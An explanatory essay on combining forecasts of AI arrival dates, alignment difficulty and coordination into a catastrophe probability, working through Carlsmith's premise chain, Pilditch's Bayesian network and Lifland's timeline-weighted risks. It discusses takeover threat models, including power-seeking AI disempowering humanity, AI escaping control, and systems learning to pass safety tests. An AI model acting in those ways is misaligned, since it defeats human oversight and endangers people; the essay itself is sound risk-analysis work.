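# Combining separate updates on AI timelines, alignment difficulty and coordination into one catastrophe probability

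## What the single number means and what goes into it

The probability of AI catastrophe, which many people call "p(doom)", is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. There are no past cases to base it on, so people who estimate it carefully split it into questions they have more evidence about: when very capable AI will exist, how hard it will be to make that AI do what its developers intend, and how far developers and governments will act together to hold back dangerous systems. News tends to bear on one of these questions at a time, and often one development raises the probability while another lowers it.

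In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely exist sometime in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would come before 2029. Suppose that, also in November, a laboratory publishes a better way to check a model's goals, and two rival governments agree on joint safety tests. Someone who had put the probability of catastrophe at 10% before all this now has one reason to raise it and two to lower it, and has to work out the net change.

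That depends, to begin with, on what the 10% was a probability of.

### The terms

Here, a catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Other writers define it differently, and the definition can greatly change the final probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith therefore had to estimate separately whether the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would qualify, and he gave this a 95% probability. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, later gave it 40%, as Carlsmith (2023) reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If disempowerment counted as a catastrophe by definition, the panel's final number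 would be two and a half times as large, with no change in its forecasts of what AI will do.

The horizon is the date by which the catastrophe must happen to count. The arrival date is when AI capable of causing it first exists, and a person's "timelines" are their probability distribution over that date. Forecasters rarely ask about exactly this threshold. The same superforecasters gave 80% to one kind of advanced AI by 2070 and 40% to "AGI", artificial general intelligence, by then. Carlsmith points out that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether they differ enough to explain so wide a gap. Anyone who borrows a published forecast, including the one for 2027, must decide how its milestone relates to the arrival date they care about.

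Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make such AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Coordination is how far developers and governments act together to slow down, test or restrict dangerous AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, draws a similar distinction between two responses to the risk. "Safety progress" is learning how to make frontier systems safe, and "capability restraint" is holding back their development, partly to allow time for that learning.

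The factors in the estimate are arrival date, alignment difficulty and coordination. Each value of a factor has a marginal probability, which is averaged over the possible values of the other factors, and many conditional probabilities, which hold only if something else is true. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is conditional because it assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader who thinks such a slowdown quite possible can't use the forecast as a marginal probability. For that reader, arrival date and coordination are dependent, meaning that learning about one changes the probability of the other.

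### By a certain year, or given that the AI arrives

"Catastrophe probability" can mean either the probability of catastrophe by some year or the probability of catastrophe given that sufficiently advanced AI gets built. In its 2023 essay contest on AI forecasts, Open Philanthropy asked separately how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control was, conditional on AGI by 2070.

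The overall probability of catastrophe and the probability conditional on advanced AI being built respond differently to news about timelines. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, illustrates this with an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your probability of dying is 8%. If the river were safe, you would pass a sign after a mile. You see no sign, so you conclude that there is a waterfall. Your probability of dying rises to 10%, but the risk given a waterfall is still 10%, because you have learned nothing about how big it is.

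News that advanced AI is more likely to come soon raises the probability of catastrophe by a fixed date, such as 2035. Taken alone, it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe given that advanced AI arrives, though an early arrival also leaves less time to prepare, which may raise that probability too. Good news about alignment lowers both probabilities. If both kinds of news come in the same month, two people can reason correctly and still report changes in opposite directions, because one is reporting the probability of catastrophe by 2035 and the other the probability given arrival.

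### Three rules

The arithmetic needs only three rules from elementary probability. The numbers here are invented, and they describe the person who stood at 10%.

The chain rule gives the probability that two things both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If there is a 50% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe arrives by 2035, and a 20% chance that it causes one by 2035 given that it arrives by then, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2035 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Later arrival adds nothing to this figure, because AI can't cause a catastrophe before AI capable of it exists.

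The averaging rule, which textbooks call the law of total probability, builds a number out of cases. The cases must cover every possibility and must not overlap. Weight the risk in each case by the probability of that case, and add:

P(C) = P(C given H) × P(H) + P(C given not H) × P(not H)

The 20% above might come from even odds that alignment is hard, with a risk of 35% if it is and 5% if it isn't: 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 20%.

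People who skip this step can hold inconsistent beliefs. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a coming model will be "scary smart". This person would put the probability of doom at 50% if they met such a model and at 10% otherwise, so their overall probability should be 42%. Asked for that total today, with the model still far off, they may well say 10%.

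Bayes' rule says how far a piece of news should shift a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If the laboratory's result was half as likely with alignment being hard as with it being easy, the ratio for "hard" is 1/2. Multiplying starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 2, so the probability that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 33%.

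This first answer to the question about the month's news leaves aside the governments' agreement. With the probability of "hard" at one third, the averaging rule gives a risk given arrival of 1/3 × 35% + 2/3 × 5% = 15%, down from 20%. If the timelines news raises the probability of arrival by 2035 from 50% to 80%, the chain rule gives 0.8 × 0.15 = 12%, up from 10%. The person should be less worried about what happens if the AI arrives, but more worried about the years before 2035.

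With arrival at 80%, the total returns to 10% only if the risk given arrival drops to 12.5%, which requires the probability that alignment is hard to fall to 25%. The laboratory's result would need a likelihood ratio of 1/3, meaning that it is three times as likely to occur if alignment is easy as if it is hard. Few safety results meet that standard, though people will disagree about particular cases. The calculation also holds the 35% and 5% risks fixed as the arrival date moves closer, which is a substantial assumption and probably too optimistic.

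### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known estimate of this kind applies the chain rule repeatedly. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith set out six claims that, if all true, amount to an existential catastrophe by 2070. They concern what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gave each claim a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true.

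| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
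| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5% and asked readers to treat it as tentative. Using the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, he got results from about 0.1% to about 40%.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He later explained the increase in *Predictable updating about AI risk* by distinguishing the total risk from the risk if such systems arrive. His earlier figures put 65% on their arrival and implied a risk of only about 8% if they arrived. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing a machine that outperformed humans in science, strategy and persuasion. If he kept the 65%, a total above 10% means a risk of more than 15% if they arrive. He grants that he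 may not have received evidence strong enough to justify doubling his estimate, and may simply have been wrong in 2021. His 2025 essay gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future but no date, so it doesn't show whether his estimate for 2070 had changed again.

These numbers are out of date, but the structure is still instructive, mostly because each premise's probability is conditional on the premises above it. In an appendix to the 2021 report, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of the argument that leaves out premise 2, and he assigns the alignment claim 35% instead of 40%. The difference comes from the missing premise, not from a change in his view of alignment. He reasoned that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a flawed one is less likely to look worth deploying.

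A change in one premise can therefore require changes to later ones. Someone who accepts the new forecast for 2027 might raise premise 1 from 65% to 95%. With the other five premises unchanged, the product is 7.5%. But Carlsmith's view of premise 3 was tempered partly by the thought that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems aim at. If the systems come in one year or five, most of that reassurance no longer applies. Raising premise 3 to 55%, an invented figure, brings the product to 10.3%. More than half of the total increase then comes from premise 3, which the forecast did not cover.

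Coordination is harder to trace because it has no premise of its own. Carlsmith cites his pessimism about international coordination as one reason for the 65% on premise 4, so the governments' agreement on joint tests should lower that figure. The agreement need not lower the 40% on premise 5, which applies only to worlds where the damage has passed a trillion dollars. If that happens despite joint testing, the testing has failed, perhaps because the systems learned to pass it, and the risk from that point could be higher than before.

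It is difficult to keep all this in mind while estimating six probabilities. Carlsmith warned that people may not properly imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises were true, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are. The superforecasters' answers are consistent with that. They gave the whole argument a 1% probability, but when Carlsmith multiplied their median answers for the six premises, he got about 0.2%. The gap is weak evidence, because the product of a group's medians need not match any one person's product, and a direct estimate can also be wrong.

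A chain like this also covers only one path to catastrophe. Power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, for instance if somebody built such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore called his estimate a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The averaging rule includes them from the start because it gives every case a weight and a risk, including those where alignment proves easy or governments cooperate well. The rule written out in full is a three-factor table with a risk for each combination of arrival date, difficulty and coordination.

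## Choosing the factors and writing down a joint table

Factors beyond these three could also matter, such as which country the first dangerous AI comes from or how well companies guard their models against theft. But anyone who adds a factor must also say how it relates to every factor already there, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, count ten pairs among five parameters and forty-five among ten. They write that most current modelers of AI risk avoid this work by assuming that their parameters are independent, which they can rarely justify. The experts at the workshop behind the paper also doubted that finer detail helps while the evidence is so thin, since it may only give "a false sense of accuracy".

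A factor is worth including if the risk varies a lot across its possible values and if news about it comes often. Arrival date, alignment difficulty and coordination meet both conditions. Model theft probably matters too, but much of its effect comes from putting the stolen model outside any agreement, so it can be included under coordination.

### Definitions that news can bear on

"Alignment is hard" is too vague to update on, because two people can agree on everything in a safety result and still disagree about whether it counts against the claim. Each factor needs values that someone could in principle check, and two values per factor are enough to start with.

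Arrival is early if AI capable of causing a catastrophe exists by the end of 2030, and late if it first exists after that. Alignment is hard if the methods laboratories now rely on would fail on such an AI even when applied carefully. Coordination is strong if, when the AI arrives, the governments of the leading AI countries are able and willing to stop any developer there from training or releasing a system that fails agreed tests. An agreement between two governments to run joint tests is evidence that coordination will be strong, but it isn't yet strong coordination, because neither government has committed to stopping anything.

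Difficulty could also have meant "still unsolved when the AI arrives". An early date would then make "hard" more likely, because researchers would have had less time. With difficulty defined as a fact about the problem, the benefit of extra years appears in the risks instead, because a hard problem is less dangerous if people have had longer to work on it. Either definition works, but someone who switches between them will count the extra years twice or not at all.

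The horizon is the end of 2100, and the table assumes that the AI arrives before then. A reader who sees a 10% chance that it doesn't can multiply the final figure by 0.9. The word "permanent" is harder to apply because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that a loss is irreversible. So for the loss-of-control half of the definition, the event to forecast is that by 2100 humans have lost control and have no realistic way to get it back.

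### The three-factor table

The inputs below are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody's forecast.

Early arrival has a probability of 40% and late arrival 60%. As a simplification, alignment has a 50% chance of being hard whatever the arrival date. Strong coordination has a 20% chance if arrival is early and 40% if it is late. This difference may arise because governments need years to set up treaties and inspections, or because strong coordination itself delays the AI. The table doesn't require a choice between these explanations, because it records only the probability of each combination.

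The chain rule turns these inputs into a probability for each of the eight cases. Early arrival with hard alignment and weak coordination, for example, has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%. The risk column gives the probability of catastrophe by any route in each case.

| Arrival | Alignment | Coordination | Probability of the case | Risk in the case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
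| Early | Hard | Weak | 16% | 60% | 9.60% |
| Early | Hard | Strong | 4% | 30% | 1.20% |
| Early | Easy | Weak | 16% | 10% | 1.60% |
| Early | Easy | Strong | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Late | Hard | Weak | 18% | 40% | 7.20% |
| Late | Hard | Strong | 12% | 15% | 1.80% |
| Late | Easy | Weak | 18% | 6% | 1.08% |
| Late | Easy | Strong | 12% | 2% | 0.24% |
| Total | | | 100% | | 22.92% |

It helps to do the sum in two stages, because the risk for each arrival date is useful in its own right. Given early arrival, the four cases have probabilities of 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%:

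0.4 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.1 × 5% = 24% + 3% + 4% + 0.5% = 31.5%

Given late arrival, strong coordination is more likely, so the probabilities are 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%:

0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 12% + 3% + 1.8% + 0.4% = 17.2%

Weighting the two by the probability of each date gives the catastrophe probability:

0.4 × 31.5% + 0.6 × 17.2% = 12.6% + 10.3% = 22.9%

Nearly three quarters of this total comes from the two cases where alignment is hard and coordination is weak, although their combined probability is only 34%.

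The table records eight risks, rather than one number per factor, because the factors change each other's effects. Strong coordination lowers the risk by 30 percentage points if AI arrives early and alignment is hard, but by only 4 points if AI arrives late and alignment is easy. No single figure for the effect of coordination would be right in both cases, and someone who had recorded only that figure could not tell how much a new treaty should reassure them.

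This setup requires twelve inputs, four probabilities and eight risks. A fourth factor with two values would double the number of risks to sixteen. Keeping three factors but giving each a middle value would raise it to twenty-seven.

### Where the risks come from

The risk column has to come from judgment. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends models of this general kind for unprecedented events because researchers can set out the conditions that would lead to a disaster without a record of past ones. That is an advantage over fitting a curve to history, but the answer is only as good as the judgments. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure. It is therefore better to fill in the risk column before there is news to react to.

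There is a published example with real estimates, though it has only one factor. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five levels of political will to deal with the danger and gave a risk of AI takeover for each. Charbel Raphael laid out the sum in a comment:

| Plan | What happens | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation buys about ten years for safety work | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
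| B | The US government secures one to three years | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | A small team inside the company works with little support | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | | 100% | | 38.15% |

Laying the estimate out in a table makes it easier to argue about, because readers can see how much an objection would change the total. Charbel Raphael objected that Plan B depends on the United States having time to spare, which competition from China might remove. He asked Anthropic's model Claude to reconsider the 13% with this in mind, and it gave about 27%. This is weak evidence for that figure, since the model was answering the person who raised the objection. If the objection applies only to Plan B, which has a probability of 10%, the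 change adds only 1.4 points to the total. The objection matters far more if it also applies to Plans C and D, as Charbel Raphael thought, since they have a combined probability of 70%.

Greenblatt's table does not include alignment difficulty as a separate factor. The 45% for Plan D is an average over worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard. If a laboratory found strong evidence that alignment was easy, Greenblatt would have to re-estimate all five risks by hand. In the three-factor table, the same evidence would change the probability of "hard" and could leave the eight risks unchanged.

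### Pilditch's network

Toby Pilditch, who specializes in modeling complex inference and says he is no expert on AI, built a much larger model in 2022. He used a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each proposition to those it directly affects. Every proposition has a small table giving its probability for each combination of true and false among the propositions that point to it.

Pilditch builds such networks from three patterns. In a chain, one proposition affects a second, which affects a third, as in Carlsmith's list of premises. In a common effect, several propositions affect the same one, as the three factors affect whether a catastrophe happens. In a common cause, one proposition affects several others, so learning about any of them changes the probability of the rest.

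He introduces the second pattern with a toy case. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building AGI is feasible, and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if it is feasible. The chain rule gives a 24% chance that somebody builds it. Now suppose the result also depends on whether people have an incentive to build AGI, and there is a 60% chance that they do. If AGI is feasible, the chance that somebody builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without. The overall chance is then 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 16.8%.

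The two results differ because the new inputs imply a 56% chance that somebody builds a feasible AGI, which contradicts the original 80%. If the incentive had been 88% likely, the longer calculation would also have given 24%. Pilditch therefore overstates the case in attributing the difference to a systematic error from leaving the incentive out. Adding a hidden factor makes people check whether they believe the average they wrote down, and the correction can raise or lower the estimate.

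The full network has eleven propositions. Five have probabilities that Pilditch set directly, and by 2070 these are:

- 65% that AGI is feasible and affordable
- 65% that a workable design exists
- 50% that its users can't recognize its dangerous features
- 40% that they don't understand the system they put it into
- 20% that this system gives it the means to cause an existential catastrophe

These determine the chances that people want the AGI, that somebody builds it, and that it has misaligned goals, can escape control and has enough power to cause the catastrophe. The last proposition is that the catastrophe happens. Because Pilditch was unsure of his inputs, he drew them 10,000 times from ranges around his central values for each date.

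| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI | 31.55% | 58.12% |
| Misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | 1.68% | 6.53% |
| The same, given that somebody has built AGI | 5.32% | 11.22% |

The standard deviations for the catastrophe figures are large, at 1.25 percentage points for the 1.68% and 4.32 for the 6.53%. Pilditch acknowledged that the last row assumes AGI exists by the stated year without accounting for when it appeared. An AGI built in 2069 therefore counts the same as one that has been running for decades.

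The way the network handles common causes makes a large difference to the joint probability. With Pilditch's central values for 2070, the marginal probabilities are 44% for an AGI design with misaligned goals, 44% for one that can escape control, and 13% for one with enough power. Multiplying these gives 2.5%, which is too low because all three require a workable design, and the product counts the 65% probability of that design three times. Counting it once, as the network does, gives 6.1% for the three together.

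The structure also saves work compared with a complete table. Eleven yes-or-no propositions have 2,048 combinations, whereas Pilditch needed 73 probabilities. Of those, 43 had to be zero, because an AGI that hasn't been built can't cause anything. The structure needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that one proposition has no direct effect on another.

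That still left thirty numbers to judge, many of which nobody had studied. Pilditch assumed, for instance, a 1% chance that people would want an AGI if users could see that it was misaligned and able to escape their control, and an 80% chance if they couldn't. He called these figures speculative. The 1% looks much too low in a race between companies or countries. With his central values, raising it to 40% lifts the 2070 result from about 1.6% to 2.2%.

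His timelines have held up worst. He gave a 5.6% chance that somebody would build AGI by 2043, which is very hard to reconcile with the forecasts of late 2026. To correct for this, we can treat feasibility and a workable design as certain in the network. With everything else unchanged, the central values then give 3.7% by 2070. A reader would have to go through the other inputs one by one to decide whether they should change too.

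Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI. Modelers can add a copy of the network for each period, but this requires even more inputs.

### Formulas with more than one branch

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) have since proposed a much smaller model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, with four probabilities, each conditional on what comes before it. The first, p₁, is the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a chosen period. If it does, p₂ is the probability that it takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. Given a takeover, p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing. If its goals don't conflict at first, p₄ is the probability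 that the AI is "non-corrigible", meaning that its goals stay the same when circumstances change and they need correcting.

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

A simple chain would leave out the second term, which covers an AI that starts out well aligned but still leads to disaster, perhaps because its side effects build up unnoticed.

Growiec and Prettner show that quite different beliefs can produce almost the same total. Someone who sets all four probabilities to 50% gets 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Someone else who is certain that the AI will arrive, but puts takeover at 30%, misalignment at 30% and non-corrigibility at 50%, gets 9% + 10.5%, or about 20%. If both then learn that the AI has arrived, the first person's probability doubles to 37.5% and the second person's doesn't change, a difference that nobody could predict from their totals alone.

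Growiec and Prettner say their inputs are illustrative because, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities. Their formula sets the risk to zero if there is no takeover and leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they think the total risk is higher than their analysis allows for. Like Carlsmith's chain, the formula has no term for coordination. Someone updating on a new treaty would have to adjust p₁, p₂ or p₃, and two people could reasonably choose different ones.

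Sienicki and Sienicki object to formulas that multiply the same factors, such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world, for every kind of danger. Such a formula gives a risk of zero whenever one factor is zero, but a person could do enormous harm with an AI that has no autonomy. They therefore treat misaligned AI, human misuse, failures within organizations and competitive pressure as separate pathways, each with its own factors, and allow the pathways to influence one another.

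This isn't an objection to the chain rule, which Sienicki and Sienicki use in one of the two branches of their own accounting:

P(existential outcome) = P(disaster) × P(existential outcome given disaster) + P(existential outcome without disaster)

Here, a disaster means a civilization-scale event, whether or not people recover from it. The second branch covers outcomes without such an event, such as people gradually handing decisions over to AI until they can't take them back. Leaving this branch out is equivalent to giving it a probability of zero. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for either branch. Their list of existential outcomes includes an irreversible collapse of civilization, which the three-factor table would count only if humans had also permanently lost control.

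A safeguard can make catastrophe less likely overall while raising the risk conditional on a disaster, so someone who looks only at the conditional risk could mistake a good policy for a bad one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of a disaster and that a quarter of disasters are irrecoverable, so the chance of an irrecoverable disaster is 5%. A new safeguard then prevents most of the recoverable disasters but few of the others. The chance of a disaster falls to 10%, and the chance of an irrecoverable one falls to 4%. The share of disasters that are irrecoverable has risen from 25% to 40%, although both kinds are now less likely.

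Each of the eight risks in the three-factor table covers every route to catastrophe at once, which makes news about a single route harder to use. If a company finds a reliable way to stop its models helping with biological weapons, the person keeping the table has to judge how much of each risk came from such weapons.

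## Averaging risk over possible arrival dates

The last step in the three-factor table was a weighted average of two risks, 31.5% for early arrival and 17.2% for late arrival. The same averaging works for any number of dates, which is useful because forecasters spread their probability over decades, and news about timelines usually moves some of it from one part of that range to another.

### The formula

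Divide the years up to the horizon into periods that don't overlap, and apply the averaging rule with those periods as the cases:

P(C) = Σₜ P(arrival in t) × P(C given arrival in t)

Here C is a catastrophe before the horizon, t is one of the periods, and Σ is the sum over all periods. The first term in each product comes from a person's timelines. The second terms together form the risk curve, which gives the probability of catastrophe as a function of the arrival date. The curve in the three-factor table has only two points, each already averaged over alignment difficulty and coordination.

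With shorter and shorter periods, the sum becomes an integral from the present to the horizon:

P(C) = ∫ f(t) × r(t) dt

Now t is an exact date, r(t) is the risk curve, and f(t) is the probability of arrival per year around that date. If f is 0.04 throughout 2031, the AI has a 4% chance of arriving that year. If r is 25% throughout the year, 2031 adds one percentage point to the total. The area under f is the chance that the AI arrives before the horizon, which may be well below 100%. If the AI arrives after the horizon or never arrives, it adds nothing to the total.

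If timelines change but the risk curve stays the same, moving probability from one period to another changes the total risk by the amount moved times the difference between the two periods' risks. In the three-factor table, the risks differ by 14.3 percentage points, so moving 10 points of probability from late to early adds 1.4 points to the total.

### Lifland's forecast from 2022

Eli Lifland, lead author on the November 2026 timelines forecast, published an estimate of this kind in 2022. For each of five periods, he gave the probability that AGI would arrive then and the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if it did. His total came to 50.45%, very close to the 50% he had started from. The last two columns below keep his risks but replace his timelines with invented ones closer to current forecasts.

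| AGI arrives | Risk given arrival then | Probability, 2022 | Contribution | Invented probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% | 50% | 30.0% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% | 30% | 16.5% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% | 12% | 6.0% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 38% | 17.10% | 8% | 3.6% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 56.1% |

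Raising the chance of AGI before 2030 from 9% to 50% increases the total by less than six points, because Lifland's risk estimates differ by only five points from one period to the next. Even certainty that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2029 would bring the total only to 60%.

Ryan Greenblatt answered the same questions with a steeper curve of 73%, 53%, 41%, 30% and 28%. Those risks average 34.6% with Lifland's 2022 timelines and 44.6% with the invented ones, an increase of ten points. The same change in timelines should therefore raise the total nearly twice as much for someone with Greenblatt's curve as for someone with Lifland's, although Greenblatt's curve would still give the lower total.

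Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note on which arrival dates to plan for, concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower if AI research becomes fully automated later. Many people would agree, but to know how much a new forecast should worry them, they also need to know how quickly the risk falls as the date gets later.

The rule also helps to catch mistakes. Suppose someone with Lifland's 2022 curve reads a new timelines forecast and reports that their probability of catastrophe has jumped from 50% to 75%. A change in dates alone can't explain the jump, since no period from 2025 onward has a risk above 60%. They must also have changed their mind about how dangerous an early arrival would be, which may be reasonable but needs its own evidence.

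### The horizon effect

The probabilities in Lifland's forecast add up to 100%, so the total includes every possible arrival date, however late. With a fixed horizon, timelines can change the total even if the risk is the same for every arrival date.

Suppose the AI has a 65% chance of arriving before the horizon and the risk of catastrophe if it arrives is 20%, regardless of when. The probability of catastrophe by the horizon is then 0.65 × 20% = 13%. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival before the horizon to 95%, that probability becomes 0.95 × 20% = 19%. It rises by almost half, even though the risk given arrival is still 20%.

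How bad this news is depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the AI would have arrived anyway, a decade or two after the horizon, the extra six points come from catastrophes that were always possible but previously fell outside the period, so humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is almost unchanged. If the AI would otherwise never have arrived, the long-run risk has increased.

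Readers often have to work out what probability of arrival a published risk figure is based on. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time. For the AI part, it adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, from *The Precipice*, and considers it reasonable if superintelligence has a high probability of arriving within the century. Ord's 10% implies a risk given arrival of 12.5% if that probability is 80%, and 20% if it is 50%. Someone who starts from the 10% and then becomes certain that superintelligence will arrive this century can't tell from that figure alone which risk to adopt.

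Conditioning the estimate on arrival avoids part of the problem. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest, puts the risk of existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 6%, given AGI by 2070. But that 6% is an average over all arrival dates up to 2070. If the risk depends on when AGI arrives, news that it will come in 2030 rather than 2060 should change the estimate, even for someone who was always sure AGI would arrive by 2070.

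### When one date can replace the whole distribution

Forecasters often publish only a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. It is tempting to look up the risk for that date and stop there. Using a single date is exactly right if the risk curve is a straight line, but the date has to be the mean, not the median. If r(t) = a − b × t, then:

P(C) = a − b × (mean arrival date)

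If the risk is 40% for arrival in 2030 and falls by half a percentage point with each later year, someone who thinks 2030 and 2050 are equally likely has an average risk of (40% + 30%) / 2 = 35%. This is also the risk for 2040, their mean date. Someone who gives 80% to 2030 and 20% to 2080 has the same mean date and the same average risk, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. But their median date is 2030, and using the risk for that year would give 40%.

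The shortcut also introduces little error if someone's whole distribution covers only a few years, because most plausible risk curves are close to straight over such a short period and the mean and median can't be far apart.

Over longer periods, even the mean date can be misleading if the risk curve bends. Suppose the risk is 60% for arrival in 2028, 20% for 2038 and 15% for 2048, because most of the benefit of extra time comes in the first decade. Someone who thinks 2028 and 2048 are equally likely has an average risk of 37.5%, but the risk at their mean date, 2038, is only 20%. If most of the benefit came in the second decade instead, the risk for 2038 might be 55%. With the other two risks unchanged, the average would still be 37.5%, but the mean date would now give 55%. Using a single date can therefore make the total risk look much too low or much too high, depending on a part of the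 curve that the person may never have thought about.

Long tails cause a different problem, because two people can have nearly the same median but very different distributions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a distribution for the arrival date of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

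| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median was one year later than Halstead's, but his 90% date was more than twenty years later. A mean can be roughly estimated from three such dates by giving the middle one a weight of 40% and the outer two 30% each. That puts Halstead's mean in about 2035 and Lifland's in about 2041. If this milestone were the arrival date, and the risk fell by half a point a year, the gap between their totals would be half a point using the medians and more than three points using the estimated means. In November both forecasters moved to much earlier dates, so these figures are useful only as an example of how much comparing medians can understate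 a gap in risk.

The single-date shortcut works worst when there is a real chance that the AI never arrives, because a distribution that includes "never" has no mean date. Suppose two people both give 60% to arrival in 2035. The first gives the other 40% to 2060, while the second gives 10% to 2060 and 30% to the AI never arriving. Both have a median of 2035. But if the risk is 20% whatever the arrival date, and the horizon is 2100, the first person's total risk is 20% and the second's is 0.7 × 20% = 14%.

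### Choices to make before averaging

The wider the periods, the more changes in the expected arrival date go unrecorded. In the three-factor table, "early" means any time up to the end of 2030. If someone expected the AI in 2029 and now expects it in 2027, nothing in the table changes, even though there are two fewer years to prepare.

To fix this, the person could split the early period in two, with an invented risk of 38% for arrival by the end of 2028 and 25% for arrival in 2029 or 2030. If the halves are equally likely, the average risk for the early period is still 31.5% and the total 22.9%. If the new forecast moves all the early probability into the first half, the total rises to 0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 17.2% = 25.5%.

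Short periods are worth the extra work where the risk curve is steep and where news keeps changing the probabilities, and wide ones are enough elsewhere. Lifland's 2022 periods were longer for later dates, which was sensible at the time, but much of the argument in late 2026 is about dates within his second period. When a period ends without the AI arriving, its probability has to be spread over the remaining periods. Lifland's first period has passed, but removing its 1% for arrival before 2025 and scaling up the rest barely changes the result, which becomes 50.3%.

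The periods must also cover every possible arrival date. Forethought compares three scenarios, with full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and deliberately leaves aside how likely each one is. These scenarios work well for comparing strategies, but anyone averaging risk over them would first have to decide where an arrival in 2030 belongs and how to treat arrivals after 2045.

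The possibility that AGI never arrives needs its own line, with a risk of zero. Lifland's forecast has no such line, and because his probabilities add up to 100%, any chance of "never" must be included in the 38% for 2060 or later, where it carries a risk of 45%. If 10 of those 38 points belonged to "never", his total risk would fall to about 46%.

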